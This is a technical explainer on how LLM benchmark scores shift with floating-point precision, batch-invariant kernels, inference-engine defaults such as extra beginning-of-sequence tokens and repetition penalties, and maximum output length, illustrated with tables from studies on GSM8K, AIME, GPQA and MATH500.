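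The identical completions alone do not rule out thread timing, because batch-invariant kernels also add numbers in a fixed order. The repeated matrix multiplication is more direct evidence against it. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition to thread scheduling, and He quotes a passage that appears in their paper as an example of this explanation. But their experiments compared different batch sizes and hardware, so the results fit He's account at least as well.

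Timing or some other source of variation within a kernel can still change the output in some set-ups. Qi and colleagues found the swapped tokens in a Qwen3-8B test with a batch size of one, so other requests could not have affected the results. Even so, one set-up produced two different texts in four runs. The variation disappeared when they turned off an attention kernel from cuDNN, an NVIDIA software library.

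Testing one prompt gives little evidence of how often outputs change. Verma ran a single prompt through Qwen3-8B in five different batches, and the text changed in only one, a batch of eight, starting at token 58. When he repeated the test five times, the text never changed.

### How far benchmark scores move

To isolate the effect of load, Xin and colleagues ran two models with greedy decoding on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, using SGLang's standard settings and sending eight questions at a time, then 64, then all at once.

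| Model | Questions with different text | Questions with a different answer | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, load changed the text of the response on 60% of questions and the final answer on 2.5%. Accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, or four questions, because most of the changes between right and wrong answers cancelled out.

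Scores can vary much more on a small benchmark with long responses. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in vLLM. They tested every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32), and repeated these 12 set-ups in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The first two models listed are reasoning models.

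| Model | BF16, AIME | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract refers to the largest standard deviation, not the difference between the best and worst scores, which must be larger. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17.5 points. Since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, the best and worst set-ups were at least six problems, or 20 points, apart.

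For this model, scores from greedy runs in BF16 varied about as much as scores from sampled runs with one response per question. In the earlier 30-question example, the sampled scores had a standard deviation of 8.9 points.

MATH500 scores varied less partly because the benchmark has more questions. Going from 30 questions to 500 would by itself reduce a standard deviation of 9.15 to about 2.2. The observed standard deviation was 1.04, probably because the model answers more of these questions reliably, so a change in wording is less likely to change whether an answer is marked correct.

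Results usually varied less in FP16 than in BF16, but for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the standard deviation on AIME was higher in FP16. Each figure comes from only 12 set-ups, so small differences between the formats may be due to chance.

Response lengths varied even more. Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each question's response length across the 12 set-ups, then averaged over questions. On AIME in BF16, this average was 9,190 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 9,349 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compared with 211 and 119 for the other two models. On MATH500, it was 2,774 and 4,015 tokens for the two reasoning models. In FP32, it was zero on AIME for all four models.

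The repetition loops that Pipis and colleagues measured probably explain part of this spread. A rounding difference could send one run into a loop that continues to the output cap, while another run finishes normally. Any method claimed to shorten a model's reasoning would need to show a reduction larger than this hardware effect.

### Computing in higher precision

FP32 computation makes the rounding differences so small that they rarely change which token is chosen. According to Yuan and colleagues, it uses about twice as much memory as BF16 and takes about twice as long.

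FP32 doesn't make the texts identical in every case. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the paper reports that texts still differed for 2.2% of questions in FP32, although an appendix gives 5.8%, compared with almost every question in BF16. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, the FP32 figure was 24% for this model and 30% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about half a percentage point.

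Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to save memory. It stores most of the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before using them. LayerCast still does all the arithmetic in FP32 but needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the output text differed for fewer than 3.4% of questions.

Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs with three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, the greedy output differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. It is slow, because the GPU writes and reads back a full FP32 copy of the weights for every token it generates. It also doesn't fix the order of additions. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of swaps falls roughly in proportion to the rounding error, so extra precision makes swaps rarer but can't rule them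 out.

Their own method, ReproFuse, also computes in FP32 but fixes the order of additions in the model's matrix multiplications. It does not use the GPUs' specialised matrix units, whose rounding varies between GPU generations, and it avoids the slow copy by converting weights to FP32 inside the processor. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The generated texts still differed on one problem in the whole test, because ReproFuse does not control the attention kernel.

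During these tests, Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs before and after midnight used different prompts. This raised the apparent difference between GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points until they used the same date in every run.

Du and colleagues applied higher precision selectively, recomputing only the final layer in FP32, and only when the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of texts that were identical in BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models that benefited, while adding less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, so the method would be of little use in most benchmark runs.

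### Fixing the order of additions

Batch-invariant kernels still produce rounding error, but it is the same every time because they divide each sum in a way that does not depend on the other requests in the batch. For example, an ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 in one batch and into fewer, larger groups in another. A batch-invariant kernel with a fixed group size of 256 always divides them into three groups of 256 and one of the remaining 232.

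Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 test, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each on one GPU with vLLM's default kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention kernel.

Both vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes based on this work. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the first version of SGLang's mode. Each test ran 50 trials with varying batches. The normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

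As of December 2026, SGLang's deterministic mode is still off by default. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, users turn it on with the flag --enable-deterministic-inference, and it also works with sampling if each request has a fixed random seed. The vLLM equivalent is still in beta, and users enable it by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models its developers have checked, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. But vLLM's *Reproducibility* limits the guarantee to the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, so it doesn't cover a second laboratory with different GPUs.

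In recent measurements, the slowdown depended heavily on the model and the load. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised median response time by 39% to 49% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, close to the 2025 figure. For the two larger models in their GSM8K test, each running on four GPUs, the time per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times the default in SGLang and 2.83 to 10.3 times in vLLM. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers with growing queues. The GSM8K test itself is a better guide for evaluators. With up to 64 questions at a time, SGLang's mode took about 1.4 to 1.9 times as long per token as the default.

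The slowdown also affects requests that don't need repeatable outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single deterministic request to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request had to use the slower kernels. This matters less for a benchmark run, where the evaluator wants every response to be repeatable and nobody is waiting for the responses.

Some research systems are faster. Xin and colleagues' Detent keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, which reduces the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the default. BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, keeps the batch's dimensions constant while its contents change, and ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Both guarantee identical outputs only with the same hardware and software set-up.

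### Many sampled runs or one FP32 run

Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators with enough computing power sample many responses per question and report the average accuracy, average length and error bars. For evaluators with only enough computing power for one greedy run, they recommend FP32.

Averaging over many sampled responses reduces the effects of both rounding and random draws. A rounding difference may change an individual response, but it hardly changes the probabilities the response was drawn from, so the average stays almost the same. Yuan and colleagues tested this on AIME with six combinations of GPU count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of pass@1 across the six combinations was 1.7 points with 16 responses per question and 0.4 points with 64.

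They attribute most of this variation to limited precision. But random draws alone could produce differences of about this size, and with 64 responses the standard deviation was higher in FP32, at 0.7 points. For a reasoning model sampled this many times, the results give little reason to use FP32.

The second option, a single FP32 run, takes about as much compute as two BF16 runs, while the sampled average takes 64. The FP32 run suits tests where the exact text matters, such as checking whether a software update has changed a model's behaviour, and benchmarks with short answers, where greedy decoding is less likely to loop.

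For a reasoning model on a small benchmark, an FP32 greedy score can be repeatable and still depend partly on chance. Greedy decoding in FP32 almost always picks the same token at each near-tie, but that token may be no better than the runner-up. The 20-point range in BF16 shows how much the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B depends on such choices. An FP32 score reflects only one set of choices and doesn't show that other, almost equally probable choices would have led to a different score.

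Evaluators can also sample many responses in a deterministic mode and record the seeds, so they can reproduce the average exactly on the same machine. However, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded responses changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, but stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling.

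## How inference software changes scores at temperature 0

Two laboratories running the same model on the same type of GPU at temperature 0 can get different scores if they use different inference engines. Some of the difference comes from rounding error, and the rest comes from default settings that change the prompt or the logits. An evaluator can correct these defaults, but small numerical differences usually remain.

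### What an engine adds between the weights and the text

The engine first turns the prompt into tokens. It may apply a chat template, which marks where each message starts and ends, and add a beginning-of-sequence token. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, vLLM adds this token by default when a harness sends plain text, but not when it sends chat messages. If a harness applies a template that already contains the token and sends the result as plain text, the model can therefore receive the token twice.

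The engine also sets the size of the context window. Ollama, which runs models locally and is built on llama.cpp, can shorten a prompt that does not fit. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports a benchmark run in which only about 2,051 tokens of each prompt reached the model, because Ollama's default window was 4,096 tokens and part of it was reserved for the response. The median prompt had about 5,500 tokens, so the models lost most of their input, including the tool definitions, and all three scored 1% or less. The only warning was in the server's log.

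A context window that is too large can also cause failures. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), Ollama gave each model its full advertised window and nearly exhausted the computer's memory. A 3-billion-parameter model failed all five runs of a planning test because each run reached the 90-second time limit. With the window set to 32,768 tokens, it passed all five. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists a different default, 2,048 tokens, so evaluators need to set the window themselves and check that the running server uses it.

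After the model computes its logits, the engine may adjust them. A repetition penalty, which still applies at temperature 0, lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive logits by the penalty and multiplying negative ones by it. Suppose the solution to Natalia's problem already contains "48/2 = 24" and now ends in "48 +". The correct next token, "24", has an invented logit of 20, and the runner-up, "26", has 19. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the logit for "24" to 18.2, so greedy decoding picks "26" every time.

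On benchmarks that involve tools, the engine must also recognise the model's tool calls. For *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same requests to several engines. Ollama rejected some models that llama.cpp could run from identical weights. SGLang returned tool calls as ordinary text unless the user had turned on a parser. A score of 0% in such a test may therefore come from the engine.

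Other features save time. Prefix caching stores the model's intermediate results for text that several prompts share, such as the worked examples before each GSM8K question, so the engine computes them only once. CUDA graphs record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, which is faster than launching each one separately. Engines can also use different attention kernels, the programs that let each token draw on earlier ones. These choices can change the rounding, although they would not affect the output if arithmetic were exact.

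### Five engines and a reference

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's Transformers library. The study tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (198 questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench v6. Every run used greedy decoding in FP16 on one H100 GPU, with a batch size of one. The test harness applied the chat templates itself so that every engine would receive the same prompts. Standard models could generate up to 2,048 tokens and reasoning models up to 32,768.

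Each score is an average over 12 random seeds. With greedy decoding, these repeats mainly test whether an engine gives the same result each time. On GSM8K, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, most combinations of model and engine produced exactly the same score in all 12 runs. SimpleQA scores always varied slightly, perhaps because another language model graded the answers.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest scores among the six implementations. The last two models listed are reasoning models.

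| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The largest and smallest gaps between implementations were both on GSM8K. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp all scored between 78.24% and 78.47%, a difference of three questions. LMDeploy scored 73.54% and Ollama 61.87%. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama scored 74.30%, while every other implementation scored close to 84%.

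In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with Transformers. This is weak evidence that the choice of engine is harmless, because most of the models' scores were far apart. The engine could still change the size of a lead. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B led Llama 3.1 8B by 6.60 points with Transformers and by 16.45 points with Ollama.

The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA. With Transformers, Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B by five questions, 35.86% to 33.33%. With LMDeploy, Qwen3 4B lost by one question, 35.35% to 35.86%.

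### Defaults behind the largest gaps

Pape and colleagues traced much of the two largest GSM8K gaps to an extra beginning-of-sequence token and a repetition penalty. Ollama added the token even in its raw mode, and LMDeploy added it for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. The table shows GSM8K accuracy with each correction applied separately.

| Engine and model | Original | Extra token removed | Penalty turned off | Transformers |
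|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% | 78.47% |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30% | 82.64% | 75.97% | 84.23% |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 73.54% | 78.24% | no penalty reported | 78.47% |

Removing the extra token almost closed LMDeploy's gap. For the DeepSeek model in Ollama, the gains from the two corrections add up to 19.02 points, more than the original gap of 16.60. The corrections probably overlap, so the separate tests don't show what score Ollama would reach with both. Neither default lowered the GSM8K score of Qwen3 4B. Its template has no beginning-of-sequence token, and turning off the penalty didn't change its accuracy.

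The defaults can also affect response length. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's responses were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama than in Transformers. The penalty may have broken some of the repetition loops that this model is prone to under greedy decoding. But accuracy was also lower in Ollama, at 27.27% compared with 33.33% in Transformers.

Sampling doesn't correct the effect of a default setting. At a temperature of 0.7, the DeepSeek model scored 61.70% on GSM8K in Ollama, almost the same as with greedy decoding. Averaging many responses would make the estimate more precise, but the extra token and the penalty would still lower the score. Changing the hardware didn't remove the gap between engines either, which was 17.21 points on an L40 GPU.

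Defaults also change between versions. Pape and colleagues used Ollama 0.13.5, but Ollama now lists a default penalty of 1.0, which has no effect. A laboratory that runs the same commands on a newer version could get a different score.

Some default settings come from the model's developer. The vLLM server reads a configuration file supplied with the model and uses the sampling settings recommended there unless the evaluator overrides them. An evaluator who sets only the temperature to 0 may still be using the developer's repetition penalty. Starting the server with the option "--generation-config vllm" prevents it from using the developer's settings.

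In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five frameworks on three models of about 1 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, vLLM and Transformers gave almost identical scores for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, their scores differed by an average of 2.5 points across 14 measures. The paper attributes this difference to kernels, which does not explain why only one model was affected. A hidden penalty may be the cause.

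Different default repetition penalties may be another cause. The study lists a default of 1.1 in Transformers and 1.0 in vLLM for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 1.0 in both for the other two models. Its description of the greedy settings does not mention the penalty. In a separate test with sampling, Masoudian and colleagues set the penalty to 1.1 in every framework, and the Qwen model's average difference from Transformers on factual benchmarks was 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 in the greedy test. The smaller difference fits the penalty explanation but doesn't prove it, because the decoding method also changed.

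A user on vLLM's forum reported a similar mismatch with the same Qwen model in *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*. Transformers and vLLM gave different greedy answers to "How are you?" within 15 tokens, even in FP32, where rounding rarely changes a token. The user's code set the penalty to 1.0 in vLLM but left it at the default in Transformers. An automated reply attributed the difference to kernels, batching and numerical precision.

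Prompt formatting alone can change scores just as much. Masoudian and colleagues also ran Llama 3.2 1B with the same weights through LangChain, a library that wraps the Transformers engine. The scores differed from those of plain Transformers by an average of 4.9 points, which they attribute to how LangChain handles prompts.

The most direct check is to compare the token IDs that each engine passes to the model, since prompts that look identical as text can differ in special tokens. vLLM can return these IDs with each response. Evaluators can also set the repetition penalty to 1.0 instead of relying on the default.

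### Numerical differences that remain

Pape and colleagues also turned off the engines' speed features one at a time. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across the engines and models they tested.

| Feature turned off | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching | −1.06 to +0.46 | −1.01 to +3.54 |
| CUDA graphs | 0 to +0.15 | −1.52 to +1.52 |

One GPQA question is worth 0.51 points, so the largest change equals seven questions. No feature consistently raised or lowered scores. Pape and colleagues also compared the models' internal results layer by layer and found that no single layer caused the changes. Small differences built up across layers until they changed a token.

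Another cause was exact ties, where two tokens have the same logit. Transformers picks the token with the lower ID number, which is no more correct than any other choice. LMDeploy searches the candidates in parallel, and Pape and colleagues describe its choice between tied tokens as arbitrary. They changed LMDeploy to follow the Transformers rule, which lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score from 35.86% to 32.32% and Qwen3 4B's from 35.35% to 34.85%. This put Qwen3 4B five questions ahead again, the same lead as with Transformers. The study's only reversal in ranking therefore depended on how the engine broke ties.

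Some gaps between engines are no larger than the variation within one engine. For Qwen3 Thinking 30B on GPQA, vLLM's scores had a standard deviation of 2.56 points across the 12 runs, so the best and worst runs must have been at least 4.9 points apart. The average scores of the best and worst implementations differed by only 3.45 points.

No engine was best for every model and benchmark. Transformers had the best average rank but led alone in only seven of the 20 model-benchmark pairs. On LiveCodeBench, the DeepSeek model scored 19.43% with Ollama and 25.14% with vLLM. A developer who tried several engines and published the best result could gain a few points without changing the model, so Pape and colleagues advise choosing the engine before the evaluation.

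### Why many texts change but the average barely moves

Even within one engine, switching the attention kernel can change the text of about half the responses. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K questions in vLLM with greedy decoding, using the FlashAttention and FlashInfer kernels. The two kernels produced different text on 52.0% of questions with a cap of 256 tokens and on 55.1% with a cap of 512. Only 0.86% of texts changed in repeated runs with the same kernel, so nearly all the difference came from switching kernels. The switch also changed 39.1% of texts for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.0% for Mistral-7B.

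With the 512-token cap, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer. The gap is six questions, too few to show that FlashInfer is better. Suppose only eight questions changed between right and wrong, seven in FlashInfer's favour and one against. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time. If more questions changed and the net gain were still six, a gap at least that large would be even more likely to occur by chance.

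Verma studied prefix caching in more detail. In a first test on 200 GSM8K prompts with a shared beginning, turning it on changed 51.5% of Qwen3-8B's outputs, 41.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 30.0% of Mistral-7B's. It also raised throughput to 1.74 times the original in a similar test with Qwen3-8B, so evaluators have a reason to use it. He then compared the verdicts on five separate sets of 200 questions. The counts below are calculated from his averages over all 1,000 questions.

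| Model | Texts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 469 | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 433 | 20 | 29 | +9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 339 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

For Qwen3-8B, 469 texts changed, but only 29 verdicts did. Most of the other changed texts probably reached the same answer in different words, and some were wrong both times. Of the 29 verdicts that changed, 15 lowered the score and 14 raised it, so the average fell by 0.1 points.

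If each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, the typical change in the score is:

SD(change in score) = √m / n

Here m is the number of changed verdicts and n is the number of questions. For Qwen3-8B, the formula gives √29/1,000, or about 0.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gives 0.7 points, so that model's gain of 0.9 points is well within what chance could produce.

Changes to individual answers don't cancel out in the average score when a software difference makes the model worse. With the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, Ollama and Transformers gave different final answers on 27.37% of questions, or about 361. Ollama's score was lower by the equivalent of 219 questions because the extra token and the penalty mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. A large drop in the average is therefore a reason to check the prompt and the logit settings before attributing it to rounding.

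### When the engine can decide a comparison

Numerical differences matter most when two models have similar scores and the benchmark is small. Suppose switching engines changes 3% of each model's verdicts, about the rate Verma found for Qwen3-8B with prefix caching. If these changes are independent between the models and equally likely to raise or lower a score, the resulting change in one model's lead over the other has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.03/n), where n is the number of questions. That is 0.7 points on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K and 1.7 points on the 198 questions of GPQA. A half-point lead could easily reverse on either benchmark, while a five-point lead would probably survive.

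The figure for GPQA may be too low, because harder questions and longer responses give small differences more chances to change the answer. The figure also leaves out the larger uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

Running both models on the same engine does not remove this variation. The same kernel can change one model's text on a question and leave the other's unchanged, so the rounding effects don't cancel out. In the GPQA reversal, both models ran on LMDeploy.

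Running two models on the same engine does not ensure that its defaults affect them equally. Ollama's extra token and penalty lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score but not Qwen3 4B's, widening Qwen's lead from 6.60 to 16.45 points. When scores are close, evaluators can correct the defaults for each model and then run both on a second engine. If the other model leads on the second engine, the benchmark has not distinguished between them.

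## How a maximum output length changes scores

Changing the maximum output length can move GSM8K scores by more than 90 points, because a response may reach the limit before it contains an answer. By comparison, switching inference engines moved scores by up to 17 points in tests by Pape and colleagues.

### The score at a given cap

Suppose a cap of c tokens lets a share F(c) of the responses finish. The remaining share, 1 − F(c), is the truncation rate, and the score is:

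S(c) = F(c) · a_finished + (1 − F(c)) · a_truncated

In this formula, a_finished is the accuracy of the responses that ended before the cap, and a_truncated is the accuracy of those that reached it. If 80% of responses finish, 90% of those are correct, and 10% of the truncated responses are correct, the score is 72% + 2% = 74%.

Accuracy among finished responses and accuracy among truncated responses also depend on the cap. Raising the cap moves some responses from the truncated group to the finished group. These responses are longer than the ones that had already finished, and they often answer harder questions.

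Verma ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding and changed only the maximum output length. A dash marks a figure he did not report.

| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% | – |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% | – |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% | – |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% | – |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% | 286.3 |
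| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | 93.25% | – | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | 93.18% | – | 293.3 |

The lengths and the last two accuracies come from a second run, which got one fewer question right than the first at 512 tokens and one more at 1,024.

Nearly all the improvement came from raising the cap from 128 to 512 tokens. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven final answers, making one correct answer wrong and correcting none. The average length rose by only 2.9 tokens because most responses had already ended before the 1,024-token cap. A high cap therefore adds little computation unless responses use the extra room.

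With greedy decoding, the response at a low cap should be the start of the response at a higher cap, apart from rounding effects. Verma's results on 512 questions fit this. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens changed 197 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. An evaluator who stores the text from one run at a high cap can therefore calculate the score at every lower cap by truncating the text and extracting the answers again. *GlyphBench* (2026), a study of models trained by reinforcement learning, instead drew new samples for each cap, which adds random variation to the curve of score against cap.

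### Right answers in truncated responses

At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses had finished, but 51.55% were correct. Even if every finished response was correct, 10.75 percentage points came from truncated responses, so at least 18% of the truncated responses were correct. If the finished responses only matched the model's eventual accuracy of 93%, that figure rises to 23%.

Most of these responses had probably reached the right number before they were cut off. On GSM8K, the text after the answer is often a check or a closing sentence. For example, a solution to Natalia's problem computes 48 + 24 = 72 before it states how many clips she sold altogether. Losing that last sentence doesn't change the score if the extractor accepts the number. The truncation rate can therefore overstate the drop in score. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were truncated, but the score was only about 42 points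 lower than at 1,024.

Some responses may have been marked correct by accident. With a 16-token limit, every response was cut off, yet 18 of the 1,319 were marked correct. A solution hardly fits in 16 tokens, so in some cases a number from the question or the first step may have happened to match the answer. But even at 64 tokens only 30 responses were marked correct, so accidental matches probably explain little of the result at 256.

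A maximum output length can also cut off an answer that the model has already found. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIME problem whose answer is 117. Qwen3-8B calculated 117 but reached the 8,192-token limit while restating it, so its output ended with "answer is 11". The study's extractor found no final answer. A rule that takes the last number would have returned 11.

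### Why reasoning models lose most

If a reasoning model reaches the cap before it finishes reasoning, the extractor can find only intermediate results or a draft of the answer. Verma also ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a cap of 256 tokens. Every response reached the cap during reasoning, so none contained a final answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 51.55% at the same cap without thinking mode. He advises against using a harness's default cap without measuring its effect.

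A maximum output length can lower a model's score even on easy questions if the model reasons at length about them. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested models on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list or adding its numbers. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens per response and scored 72.23%. They report that accuracy fell from 72% to 44% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, apparently for this model. Phi-4, a model of the same size without the reasoning training, scored 78.92% without the cap and averaged only 379 tokens, so the same cap would probably have cut short few of its responses. If Phi-4's score stayed the same, the cap would widen its lead from about 7 points to about 35.

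Zeng and colleagues measured a similar drop on competition mathematics. They ran Qwen3-4B in thinking mode with caps of 8,192 and 2,048 tokens and kept the other decoding settings the same.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 8,192 cap | Accuracy, 2,048 cap | Average length, 8,192 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 7,683 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 59.0% | 4,195 |
| AMC | 72.3% | 32.5% | 6,274 |
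| OlympiadBench | 55.4% | 26.2% | 6,376 |
| Average | 62.4% | 31.94% | 6,132 |

The lower cap truncated 93.3% of responses. The 6.7% that finished could have contributed at most 6.7 points, so at least 25 of the 31.94 points came from truncated responses. In examples that Zeng and colleagues print, the model boxes an answer in its working before it writes up its solution. An extractor that accepts these draft answers can credit a response that never reached its final answer.

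The 8,192-token scores may also be too low. Responses on AIME averaged 7,683 tokens, which suggests that many were cut off at that cap too. The full effect of the 2,048-token cap on AIME may therefore be larger than 20 points.

A much larger model shows the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.4% on the four benchmarks with a budget of 2,048 tokens and 88.0% with 8,192. Its AIME score rose from 10% to 80%. Zeng and colleagues describe the smaller budget as an instruction in the prompt to think for at most 2,048 tokens. But two other models in the same comparison, Qwen3-Next-80B and Kimi K2, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and scored 0%. An instruction alone is unlikely to produce that exact average, so those two models probably had a hard cap as well as the instruction.

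### When cut-off reasoning scores below no reasoning

A model can do worse with a truncated chain of reasoning than with none. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) recorded how many tokens four hosted models used without a limit, then allowed them 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. These are some of the results on AIME problems.

| Model and budget | Step-by-step reasoning | Direct answer |
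|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 50% | 17% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 30% | 7% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 10% | 17% | 67% |

Grok 4.1 was the exception. It still scored 83% with step-by-step reasoning at 10% of its usual length, and Su and colleagues do not establish why.

They suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the other models. A model forced to answer halfway through might invent a conclusion that contradicts its working. A simpler explanation is that many of the cut-off responses contained no answer. The study's success rate does not distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

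The two methods also had different token limits, because each limit was a percentage of the tokens that method normally used. The scores are consistent with a set of 30 problems, of which DeepSeek-V3.2, limited to half its normal tokens, would have solved 16 by answering directly and five by reasoning. That gap is too large to be explained by chance. A reasoning model's score under a tight limit can therefore understate what it could do by answering directly.

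### What to do with truncated responses

Evaluators can count truncated responses as wrong, exclude them, rerun them with a higher limit or force an answer from the unfinished text. Each choice can bias the score, because harder questions draw longer responses, which are more likely to be truncated. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that over 75% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses on AIME were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500.

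Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. With no output limit, a model answers 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly, for a score of 65%. A limit then cuts off 5% of the easy responses and 60% of the hard ones, regardless of whether they would have been correct. The score falls to 50.8% if truncated responses count as wrong, but rises to 75.2% if they are excluded, because most of the remaining responses are to easy questions.

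A benchmark can count truncated responses as wrong. The score then has a clear meaning, the share of questions answered correctly within the cap, but it understates what the model could do with a higher cap. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, kept 17 truncated responses that had no final labels in the total and gave them no credit.

*GlyphBench* uses a more lenient rule, under which a truncated response can still count as correct if the extractor finds the right answer in it. In Verma's test at 256 tokens, counting every truncated response as wrong would have given a score of at most 40.8% instead of 51.55%. "Counted as wrong" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator also says how truncated responses that contain an answer are scored.

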